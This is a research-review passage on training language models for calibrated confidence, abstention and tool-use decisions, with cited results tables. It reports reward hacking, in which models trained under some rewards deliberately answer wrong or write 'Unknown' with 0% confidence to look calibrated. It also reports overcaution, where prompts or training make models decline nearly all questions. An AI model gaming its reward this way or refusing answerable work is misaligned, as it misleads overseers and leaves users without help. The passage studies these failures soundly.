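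Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern. With RLCR, calibration error was 10% on mathematics and 25% on other subjects, compared with 26% and 49% when the reward was for right answers only. A version that first learned from another model's examples of uncertainty analysis lowered the error on other subjects to 18%, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The higher error on other subjects fits Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence follows accuracy closely only on questions similar to those used in training.

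### When a reward pays for wrong answers

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared RLCR's reward with others that look almost the same. Under some of these, a model can score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence in it. If training doubles the Brier penalty, for example, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). That is negative when p is below one half, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

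The table shows what happened when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with some of the paragraphs removed.

| Reward | When failing on purpose pays more | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier score (as in RLCR) | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and double Brier score | p below 0.5 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
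| Right answers and logarithmic score | p below about 0.65 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | Whenever the model isn't certain | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on hard questions and about a sixth on easy ones, which is consistent with it giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of the models trained with such rewards wrote "Unknown" and reported 0% confidence, which would make them look very well calibrated even though they gave no answer.

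The theory doesn't predict when a model will learn the trick. With the same doubled penalty, accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed on another. A reward that is safe in theory can also reduce accuracy. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, which never rewards wrong answers, cut accuracy on the easy problems of the first set from 53% to 33%. The experiments used small models, with about two to four billion parameters, and larger ones may learn such tricks more or less easily.

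Tan, Lin and colleagues also show that rewards like RLCR's are closely related to the exam with a stated penalty. Suppose a model reports confidence q, and an examiner then draws the threshold t at random, with low thresholds more likely than high ones (the density is 2(1 − t)). If q is above t, the examiner grades the answer by Kalai and colleagues' rule, and otherwise counts it as "I don't know". On average, a right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q², which is exactly RLCR's reward.

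Seen this way, RLCR trains a model for many different penalties at once, but only 4% of the examiner's thresholds are above 0.8. Mistakes lose more points in those exams, but the reward still barely changes with differences in reported confidence close to certainty. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 99.8% loses only 0.002 of its reward. With the calculator from the earlier examples, whose threshold was 0.997, the same model would skip the calculator and lose 0.235 points per question. To train a model to make good decisions about when to use a calculator, a developer would need a reward that puts more weight on high thresholds, or a fixed rule for using the calculator.

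### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Other methods train a model to decide directly whether to abstain, without a percentage. An early one, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), compares the training questions with what the model already knows, then trains it to answer the questions within its knowledge and decline the others. The researchers reported that declining carried over to other tasks. One drawback is that the labels are based on what the model could answer before training, which may change as it learns.

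Newer methods use reinforcement learning. TruthRL, for example, gives the model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and r for abstaining, where r is normally 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so the model should answer when p is above (1 + r)/2. A developer should be able to make the model more cautious by raising r, or bolder by lowering it.

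In practice, changing the reward for abstaining, r, hardly changes how often a model answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each of three models with r at 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 75%, 50% and 25%. At those settings, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9% of the questions in a trivia test. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth it varied by about seven points, but in the wrong direction, with the model answering less often as the reward for abstaining fell. One likely reason is that this kind of training learns from differences between attempts at the same question. Once a model abstains on every attempt, all the attempts score the same and it can't learn from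 them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then investigated why TruthRL has a lower error rate. They compared it with the original model plus separate software that withheld answers with high semantic entropy, with both answering the same share of questions. The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those that the software withheld. TruthRL was no better at choosing what to decline, and its advantage came from giving more right answers.

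So they trained the model only to be right, then fitted a separate probe to the trained model and withheld answers on which the probe's confidence was low. At the same coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and about eight points lower than R-Tuning's. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B, so it is fair to call the two methods about equal. But the separate probe is clearly easier to adjust, because an operator can change its threshold in a moment, while changing TruthRL's behaviour requires retraining, which has little effect.

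The method's training for right answers often made the model's own confidence signals worse at ranking answers, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. The method relies partly on a newly fitted probe to correct this, and the probe mostly did. All the tests used factual questions and models with at most eight billion parameters.

### Can a model abstain too much?

Some attempts to encourage abstention make a model decline almost every question. When Zong and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set that includes many obscure facts. Training can have a similar effect. After training with UCPO, another reinforcement learning method in the comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered 14.7% of one question set, and 27% of those answers were wrong. If the original model had answered the same share of questions,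 using a semantic entropy threshold to decide which, 20% of its answers would have been wrong.

I-CALM tries to avoid this with a longer prompt and no training. The prompt asks the model for its confidence as a percentage, states the points for each outcome, and adds principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues also made the model give a best guess after each abstention, to see what it had withheld. The table shows their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last column is calculated from the others using I-CALM's points: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining.

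| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among answers | Right answers withheld | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 1% | −5 |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 53% | 45 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% | 34 |

The plain instruction made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right, which Zong and colleagues call excessive abstention. I-CALM's abstentions fell more selectively on mistakes. Yet under I-CALM's own scoring, the plain instruction scores higher than I-CALM, and so would a model that never answered, with 40 points. GPT-5 mini was still answering too often for the stated rewards. Coverage alone can't show whether a model abstains too much, because that depends on the penalty for a mistake and on who takes over when the model abstains.

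Removing the percentage from this prompt reduced coverage from 56% to 25% and made the abstentions less selective. For GPT-5 mini, however, software that ranked answers by stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM at the same coverage, with 32% of answers wrong.

### Questions that have no answer

Some questions, unlike those discussed so far, have no right answer or leave out information needed to find it. For example, a dog's owner might ask how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 questions that no model should answer outright. These included questions with false premises and mathematics problems from which the researchers had removed facts needed for a solution.

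Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two models trained this way, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained correctly 24% less often on average than versions without that training, and the drop appeared even in mathematics and science, their strongest subjects. Letting the models reason for longer generally raised accuracy on problems with answers but further worsened abstention. The models often invented facts that the problems left out. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can detect that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

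Rewarding models for right answers plausibly makes them less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of open models through its training stages and found that the stage with this reward reduced abstention. Because a program has to check the answers, nearly all the training problems are solvable, and a model is never rewarded for objecting to the question.

The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. The drop also may not occur in every reasoning model. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models, but GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA's questions, while o4-mini declined 3%. However, SimpleQA tests whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge, and a model could do that well but still fail to notice when a question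 is missing information.

Confidence training may not close that second kind of gap. Tan, Lin and colleagues leave open whether a model should respond to such a question with "not enough information" at 100% confidence or with a guess at close to 0%. RLCR's reward allows the guess, since a wrong answer incurs no penalty if the model reports 0% confidence. The dog's owner would find a request for the dog's weight much more useful than a dose given with 0% confidence.

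## Can training teach a model when to use a tool?

Developers can also directly train a model to decide when to call a tool, instead of training its confidence and using a threshold to decide. In *Toolformer*, an influential early attempt, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) did this without rewards. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of web text. They prompted the model to insert possible tool calls into the text, ran the calls, and kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict. Then they trained the model on the text with the calls they had kept.

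Toolformer gives the example of a sentence in which 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. The model can insert a calculator call for 400/1,400 just before "29%". The researchers compared the model's prediction loss over the next five tokens with and without the result, and filtered out calls whose results didn't lower the loss enough. A token's loss is −ln of its probability, and the first of the five tokens has a third of the total weight. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.02 by itself and 0.9 after seeing the calculator's result. The loss on that token falls by about 3.8, which lowers the weighted total by about 1.3 and would pass a threshold of 1. After "2 + 2 =", the model might already give "4" a probability of 0.99. A calculator's result could then lower the total by only about 0.003, so the filter would remove the call.

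Toolformer's training filter keeps a tool call only where the model predicts badly without it, so it tests whether that particular model needs the tool. But the trained model still called its question-answering tool on 98.1% of the short factual statements it had to complete. Schick and colleagues had encouraged this by starting a call whenever the marker for one was among the ten most likely next tokens. The calls did help, since Toolformer beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5 to 19 percentage points.

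The filter measures whether a result helps predict existing text, which isn't quite the same as whether it helps answer a question. In these tests, Toolformer could also make only one call per input. Many newer methods instead use reinforcement learning and let the model call tools during each attempt.

### What a reward for right answers teaches

Under the usual reward, a model earns one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. If it is right with probability p by itself and q after calling a tool, calling earns more on average whenever q is even slightly greater than p. For example, a model that gets a kind of problem right 97% of the time by itself and 98% of the time with a tool earns an average of 0.01 more points per question by calling. Training therefore pushes it towards calling every time. That is a good policy for a calculator, which takes almost no time or money to use,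 but a bad one for a slow or expensive tool. The reward is the same in both cases because it depends only on whether the answer is right.

This reward also doesn't discourage tool calls that make no difference. The simplest methods reinforce everything in a successful attempt, including any needless calls. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Learning When Not to Act* that models in training often make very few attempts without a tool, so there is little evidence of which questions they could have answered alone.

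These effects probably explain much of the increase that Zeng and colleagues saw, from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), calls on number puzzles rose less, from under one per attempt to about one, and accuracy rose too.

Training doesn't always increase the number of tool calls, though. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model with tools for examining images fell from about 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 during reinforcement learning. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per question. Another version, which first went through a training stage that rewarded tool use itself, made three to five calls per question in the next stage, even though tool use no longer earned extra reward.

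Comparing p and q can also explain these results, because q depends on how well the model currently uses the tool. A model that writes poor requests or misreads the results has a low q, so training may teach it to avoid the tool before it learns to use it properly. A drop in calls could therefore mean that the model has learned to skip unnecessary calls or that it has stopped using a useful tool.

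### How large should the charge for a call be?

The obvious remedy is to deduct a charge k from the reward for each call. Calling then pays only when

p < q − k.

If a tool is right 98% of the time and each call carries a penalty of 0.1, the model should use the tool only when its own chance of being right is below 88%. The table gives the threshold for other penalties, and for a search engine that leads to the right answer only half the time.

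| Charge per call | Call if p is below (tool right 98% of the time) | Call if p is below (tool right 50% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.002 | 0.978 | 0.498 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | Never |

The decision rule near the start of this report set the threshold at q − c/(1 + L), so the charge should be c/(1 + L). When a mistake loses four points, the charge is 0.1 for the person, since asking the person deducts half a point, and 0.002 for the calculator, since using it deducts a hundredth. If a developer used 0.1 for the calculator, a model that was right 90% of the time would learn to answer alone and would average 0.5 points per question. With a calculator that was right 98% of the time, it would have averaged 0.89.

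Too large a penalty for calling a tool does the most harm on hard questions, because tools are often less reliable there too. With a penalty of 0.6, the search engine in the table is never worth calling, even on questions that the model always gets wrong. A penalty can also prevent a model from learning to use a tool at all. If the model's first calls raise its accuracy by only five percentage points, a penalty of 0.1 outweighs that gain, and the model won't get the practice it needs to make better calls.

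Newer methods vary the penalty for tool calls by task. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalizes extra searches only on questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets a limit on calls for each task, which rises with the number of steps the task requires, and penalizes only the calls beyond that limit. It also includes tasks that need no tool, on which a model scores 1 if it makes no calls and 0 otherwise.

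Chen and colleagues make the charge depend on how often the model succeeds. For each training question, the model makes 16 attempts, at least two of them with the tools switched off. If a share d of the attempts is wrong, the reward for a right answer is multiplied by

d + (1 − d)ε,

where ε is 1 for an attempt with no more calls than the most economical right one, and smaller for each call beyond that. Suppose ε is 0.8 after one extra call. If all 16 attempts are right, the extra call takes 0.2 off the reward. If only two are right, it takes off 0.025, so the model can keep experimenting with the tool.

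Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this cut Qwen2.5-7B's average number of calls on factual questions from 2.87 to 2.08, and its answers improved. But on mathematics the average rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The model still made 1.01 calls per problem on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, though it had got 90.2% of them right without tools. It made slightly fewer, 0.93, on the much harder 2025 AIME competition problems. So the method reduced repeated searching, but it didn't teach the model to save the code interpreter for hard problems.

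Accuracy on mathematics rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but the method also changes how much weight training gives individual words, which could explain the gain. Small differences between methods are also hard to interpret. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that tool-use scores can change substantially with the random seed, the system prompt and how the software formats a conversation.

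A model may also make fewer tool calls because it thinks more before each one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned at length before acting did better overall than agents that called tools quickly and often. The agents that reasoned longer made fewer calls, and over 70% of those calls succeeded.

### Learning from labelled examples

A developer can show a model examples of good decisions instead of relying on rewards to shape its behaviour. For *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) built a set of more than 3,000 questions that each mix parts language models handle well with parts they handle badly. A question might combine simple arithmetic with a difficult calculation, or a settled fact with one that changes every year.

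GPT-4o split each question into steps and marked each step to be answered either from the model's own knowledge or with a tool. It then worked through the steps, calling tools where needed, and wrote a reason for each decision. The researchers trained five Llama and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to imitate the results.

On average, the trained models used tools 24% less and scored 37% higher, in relative terms, than the best untrained alternative. Much of the gain in score came from tasks where the tool was asking the user a question. Four of the five models asked more often after training, so the method corrected too little tool use as well as too much. On mathematics, accuracy changes ranged from a loss of 6.25 percentage points to a gain of 5.5.

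The training partly carried over to GSM8K, which wasn't in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B cut its tool calls from 2.53 per problem to 0.76, and its accuracy stayed at about 83%. It had got 82% right without tools, so most of the remaining calls were probably needless too.

A weakness of this method is that every model learns from the same labels. Without tools, Mistral-7B got 17% of the mathematics questions right and Llama-3.1-70B got 70%, yet both learned to call a tool on the same steps. A model can learn from these labels which kinds of step are usually hard for language models, but not which are hard for it in particular.

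In *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used each model's own accuracy to decide which training examples should show a tool call. They asked the model each training question several times and calculated the share of right answers. If the share was above a threshold, the example showed the model answering directly. Otherwise it showed a tool call. They trained on 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: arithmetic with a calculator, trivia with a search tool, and competition mathematics with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, as the tool.

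The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The figures in brackets are estimates of the accuracy the model would have had if it had made the same share of tool calls at random, assuming that training didn't change its ability to answer without the tool.

| Task | Accuracy with no calls | Accuracy with a call every time | Before training: calls, accuracy | After training: calls, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
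| Arithmetic | 63.0% | 99.0% | 75.0%, 90.3% (90.0%) | 45.2%, 96.7% (79.3%) |
| Trivia | 62.5% | 95.8% | 78.0%, 89.5% (88.5%) | 42.3%, 91.1% (76.6%) |
| Mathematics | 51.4% | 96.2% | 50.1%, 73.1% (73.8%) | 55.5%, 93.1% (76.3%) |

Before training, the model's choices of when to use a tool were about as good as random choices with the same number of calls. After training, its choices gave accuracy 14 to 17 percentage points higher than random ones. On arithmetic, a model with perfect judgement would have used the calculator on the 37% of problems it got wrong without it, and the trained model came close to that.

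The researchers also tried labels based on how consistent the model's answers were, which don't require an answer key. With these labels, Llama-3.1-8B used the calculator on 30.9% of the problems but got only 80.1% right. One would expect this if the model repeats some of its mistakes, because a consistent wrong answer then becomes an example of when to answer directly.

Whether the trained model scores higher than one that always uses the calculator depends on the penalty for using it. Xu, Wang and colleagues deducted 0.2 of a right answer, and with that penalty the trained model scores clearly higher. But always using the calculator gives an accuracy 2.3 percentage points higher, so it scores better whenever the penalty is below about 0.04. The penalty in the earlier examples was 0.002, so there the trained model would have scored lower than one that always uses the calculator.

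A developer also has to retrain this kind of model if the charge changes. In a second version, the model gives an answer and a confidence score, and software calls the tool if the score is below an adjustable threshold, as with the probe that Sun and colleagues used. This version did about as well, but the model has to produce an answer before the software can decide whether to call the tool.

### Credit for each step of an attempt

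Kumar and colleagues' method, CARL, also uses the model's own record, but within reinforcement learning. It rewards only right answers. Its main change is to identify which steps of an attempt made the right answer more likely and reinforce those steps.

First, CARL divides each attempt into segments. Each tool call has two segments. In the first, the model reasons and writes the call. In the second, it reads the tool's output and writes a short summary, which replaces the output in the text. The model gives its answer in a final segment, so an attempt with two calls has five segments and one with no calls has only the answer segment.

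Second, it trains a critic, a small addition to the network that reads the text so far and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. The researchers first sorted about 16,000 questions by whether the untrained model could answer them alone (at least one success in five attempts). They then collected 32,000 attempts, half with tools forbidden and half with tools required, and trained the critic to predict whether each would produce the right answer. Its training penalty is the squared error, like the Brier score in the last section.

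Third, each segment gets credit equal to the change in the critic's estimate between the segment's start and end. For the last segment, the credit is the result, 1 or 0, minus the estimate before that segment. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the director of a film was born. The search finds a passage with the director's name and year of birth, but the model's summary keeps only the name. The search gets a credit of +0.28 and the summary gets −0.22. The table uses these two numbers, and the other numbers in the table are invented.

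| | Useful call | Misread result | Useless call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the start | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| After the tool's output | 0.58 (credit +0.28) | 0.58 (+0.28) | 0.95 (0) |
| After the summary | 0.70 (+0.12) | 0.36 (−0.22) | 0.95 (0) |
| After the answer | Right (+0.30) | Wrong (−0.36) | Right (+0.05) |
| Total credit | +0.70 | −0.30 | +0.05 |

If every step in an attempt received the same credit, training would discourage the good search in the second column because a bad summary followed it, and would slightly encourage the useless call in the third.

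The credits in each column add up to the result minus the first estimate, so CARL redistributes credit without penalizing calls. With an accurate critic, calling should still be the better choice whenever q is greater than p, so in theory CARL shouldn't teach a model to skip a tool that is even slightly more reliable than the model itself. But it can help the model learn sooner that a call is useless or harmful.

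That seems to have happened with search. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B trained with CARL, the same model trained with Search-R1 (an earlier method that rewards only the final answer), and the untrained model told to always use its tools.

| Method | Questions it could answer alone: used a tool | Questions it could answer alone: accuracy | Other questions: used a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use tools | 100% | 72.4% | 100% |
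| Search-R1, best version | 82.6% | 77.2% | 95.4% |
| CARL | 38.6% | 87.0% | 97.8% |

On questions the model could answer alone, CARL used tools 53% less often than Search-R1 and was 9.8 percentage points more accurate. The search engine matched keywords and often returned irrelevant passages, so searching probably hurt accuracy on these questions, and a reward for right answers was enough to discourage it. The calculator results also fit this explanation. The trained model made only 0.04 calls per problem on GSM8K, where using the calculator every time would have barely improved its accuracy.

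A model that gets a question right only once in five tries doesn't reliably know the answer, so some of the remaining searches must have been useful. CARL still used a tool on 33.5% of the questions that the smaller Qwen2.5-3B had got right all five times, compared with 84.1% for Search-R1.

The critic distinguished questions the model could answer on its own from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.93 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.85 for the smaller one. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because the five question sets differ so much in difficulty. On its own, the larger model could answer 97% of GSM8K but only 7% of MuSiQue, whose questions each require combining several facts. If the AUROC covers all five sets together, as the critic's other published figures do, predicting from a question's set alone would give about 0.87 for the larger model and 0.89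 for the smaller.

The model's behaviour is more convincing evidence. All the questions in the last table came from three sets that required searching, and the model skipped the search on 61% of the questions it could answer without it and 2% of the rest. It couldn't have done that just by recognising which set a question came from.

Averaged over those three sets, the larger model's accuracy was 42.2% with CARL and 35.5% with whichever version of Search-R1 did better. For the smaller model, the figures were 35.4% and 25.8%. Only about a third of the larger model's gain came from questions it could answer alone. The rest came from questions that needed a search, so CARL's training seems to have improved how the model searched and read the results more than it improved the decision to search. Switching to a commercial search engine helped more than CARL did on MuSiQue, where CARL raised accuracy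 from 22.1% to 30.4% and the switch then raised it to 45.0% without further training.

The separate credits seem to matter. In the 3-billion-parameter model, judging every segment by the final result instead of by the next estimate cut average accuracy across the five sets from 48.0% to 40.9%. Preparing the critic matters just as much, since accuracy was 39.8% without it. For the larger model, this preparation takes about 420 hours on a high-end graphics processor, roughly as much as the main training run.

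Kumar and colleagues measured selective tool use only in the two Qwen2.5 models. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points over the best version of Search-R1, but they didn't report how well its critic separated the questions. All three are small open models from 2024. A much stronger model could answer more questions without a tool and would probably gain less from CARL, just as the larger Qwen model gained less than the smaller one.

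### Handing over to a stronger model

A stronger model can serve as the tool, which raises the same question of when to call it. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) taught small models to mark their own answers to help decide when to call a stronger one. Their method, Self-REF, adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary, one meaning "confident" and one meaning "unconfident". The researchers ran the model on training questions, attached the "confident" token to its right answers and the "unconfident" token to its wrong ones, and then trained the model to produce the tokens itself. For wrong answers, they trained it to produce only the token, so that it would not learn to repeat its mistakes.

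The model's confidence in an answer is the probability of the "confident" token after that answer, divided by the combined probability of the two confidence tokens. If the confidence falls below a threshold, software sends the question to the larger model. The table shows the smallest share of questions that had to go from Llama3-8B to Llama3-70B for the pair to be about as accurate as Llama3-70B alone.

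| Question set | Self-REF | Token probabilities after fine-tuning | Confidence stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 90% | 100% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 49% | 70% | 75% |
| GSM8K | 65% | 70% | 92% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 40% | 80% | 100% |

On MMLU, this arrangement was about twice as fast as using the larger model for every question. Part of the speedup comes from ordinary fine-tuning, because the small model had trained on similar questions and the large one hadn't. The method in the second column had the same advantage but still required many more hand-offs on three of the four sets.

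Better calibration didn't always lead to better hand-offs. On MMLU, the fine-tuned token probabilities had a much better Brier score than Self-REF (0.206 against 0.320), but using them meant handing off more than twice as many questions. As with models A and B earlier in this report, ranking mattered more than calibration.

The ranking got worse on unfamiliar questions. When Chuang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on OpenbookQA and tested it on MMLU, it had to hand off 70% of the questions, compared with about 40% after training on MMLU itself. The share it could keep therefore fell by about half, from 60% to 30%. They describe the loss as slight, which is fair for their other model, Mistral-7B, whose handoff share rose only from 70% to 75%. The published shares also come from the thresholds that worked best on the test questions, whereas an operator would have to choose a threshold before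 seeing the questions.

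## When do models turn to a person or a checker, and does it help?

Like a calculator, a search engine or a stronger model, a person can supply answers. People take longer, charge more and make mistakes, so the hand-off rule gives them a lower q and a higher c. A checker instead judges an answer the model has produced. If the model never produces a right answer, a checker can at best reject the wrong ones.

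Whether it is worth asking a person also depends on who else is asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is only sometimes available and answers questions from several agents. While it waits, an agent can do work that doesn't depend on the reply, or keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. An agent with more of this independent work may ask sooner, since waiting wastes less of its time, but asking sooner puts more demand on the person.

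### What a checker adds

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a checker passes 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and the checker passes 665 of them. It also passes 30 of the 300 wrong ones. So 665 of the 695 answers that pass are right, or about 96%.

If a mistake loses four points, as in the earlier examples, a model that gives every answer averages −0.5 points per question. Giving only the answers that pass the checker raises the average to 0.545, and sending the rejected ones to the person raises it to about 0.62. Asking the person every time averages 0.25, so the checker is worth using if using it deducts less than about 0.37 points per question.

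How much a pass proves depends on the model as well as the checker. If the checker passes a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the odds that a passed answer is right are

p/(1 − p) × s/f.

Here s/f is 9.5.

| Chance of being right before the check | After a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 70% | 96% |
| 90% | 99% |

With this checker, a model needs only about 30% confidence to answer rather than abstain, down from 80%. Someone still has to know whether the model's confidence on a question is above or below 30%. Retrying until an answer passes can also backfire. If the model always gets a question wrong and the checker's mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten different wrong answers will pass.

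A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Barring bugs, it rejects every invalid proof, so f is zero and any proof that passes can be trusted, even if the model succeeds only 1% of the time. The accuracy of the model's estimate of p then affects only how much computation is used. With independent attempts, a model needs 1/p tries on average, or 100 tries at 1% and fewer than two at 70%, so a good estimate helps it decide whether to start and when to give up.

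A proof assistant checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match what the user asked. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and Lean accepts a proof that a − b is never negative.

Such mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose 5% of formal statements are mistranslated in a way that makes them trivial to prove, and the model can prove only 10% of the faithful ones. About a third of the proofs that pass would then be proofs of the wrong statement. The model or a person still has to judge whether the translation is faithful.

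### Do agents foresee their own failures?

Most tasks have no proof assistant, and the most readily available checker is the model itself. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this checking on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent did the work, and another agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before the work began, partway through, or after reading the finished code.

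| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Average forecast after review | AUROC before the work | AUROC after review | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

These reviewers are much worse than the checker in the example. They gave 72% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success. If an operator accepted every attempt with a forecast of 70% or more, only about 35% of the accepted code would work, even assuming that every working solution was accepted. The share among all attempts was 28%.

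Reading the finished code seems to make a model less critical. On one task, the model forecast a 45% chance of success before starting, because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible solution, the reviewer put the chance that it was correct at 82%, but the code failed. All three models ranked tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before the work than after an ordinary review, though with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

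Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut the share of failed attempts given a 70% or higher chance of success from 72% to 45%, but cost about twice as much. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the forecasts fell about equally for working and failed code, so they were no better at ranking working code above failed code. An operator could correct such overconfidence more cheaply with a formula fitted to past results. For the other two models, the forecasts fell more for failed code, but again the difference could be chance.

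Forecasts made during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. It fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed, so a rule that called in a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted the wrong tasks.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had asked the working agent itself for a forecast after every tool call, on 499 tasks from an easier set, SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing than after their first call, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. The two studies disagree about whether confidence rises or falls, but in both, seeing more of the work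 often failed to improve the ranking.

Barkan and colleagues also tested forecasts on 1,140 short Python problems, with reasoning mode off so that the models couldn't solve a problem before forecasting. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier problems from harder ones better than chance. Newer models were generally no better, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily.

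In a third experiment, each model received nine contract offers in a row, each to solve one Python problem. The model could decline a contract, but if it accepted, it earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. It could solve half of the problems, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which problems it could solve. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many contracts as before and roughly broke even.

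Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made reasonable decisions given their estimates, but that the estimates were too high. In this report's terms, that would be a failure of monitoring rather than control. The conclusion is a little generous to the models, because the researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions. If a model's decisions only partly reflected its stated confidence, it would look risk-averse rather than inconsistent.

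### Asking about an unclear request

An agent may be able to do a task but not know which task the user wants, and no calculator can supply that information. If a request has two equally likely readings, guessing scores −1.5 on average under the usual points, while asking the user and then getting it right scores 0.5.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

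Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in some of those cases it probably should have asked.

Testing whether agents ask at the right moments requires tasks with known gaps. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such tasks, half database queries and half programming, each with three to five gaps or contradictions. For instance, one query asks for the number of "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question concerned one of the gaps.

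| Model | Database: gaps asked about | Database: relevant questions | Programming: gaps asked about | Programming: relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

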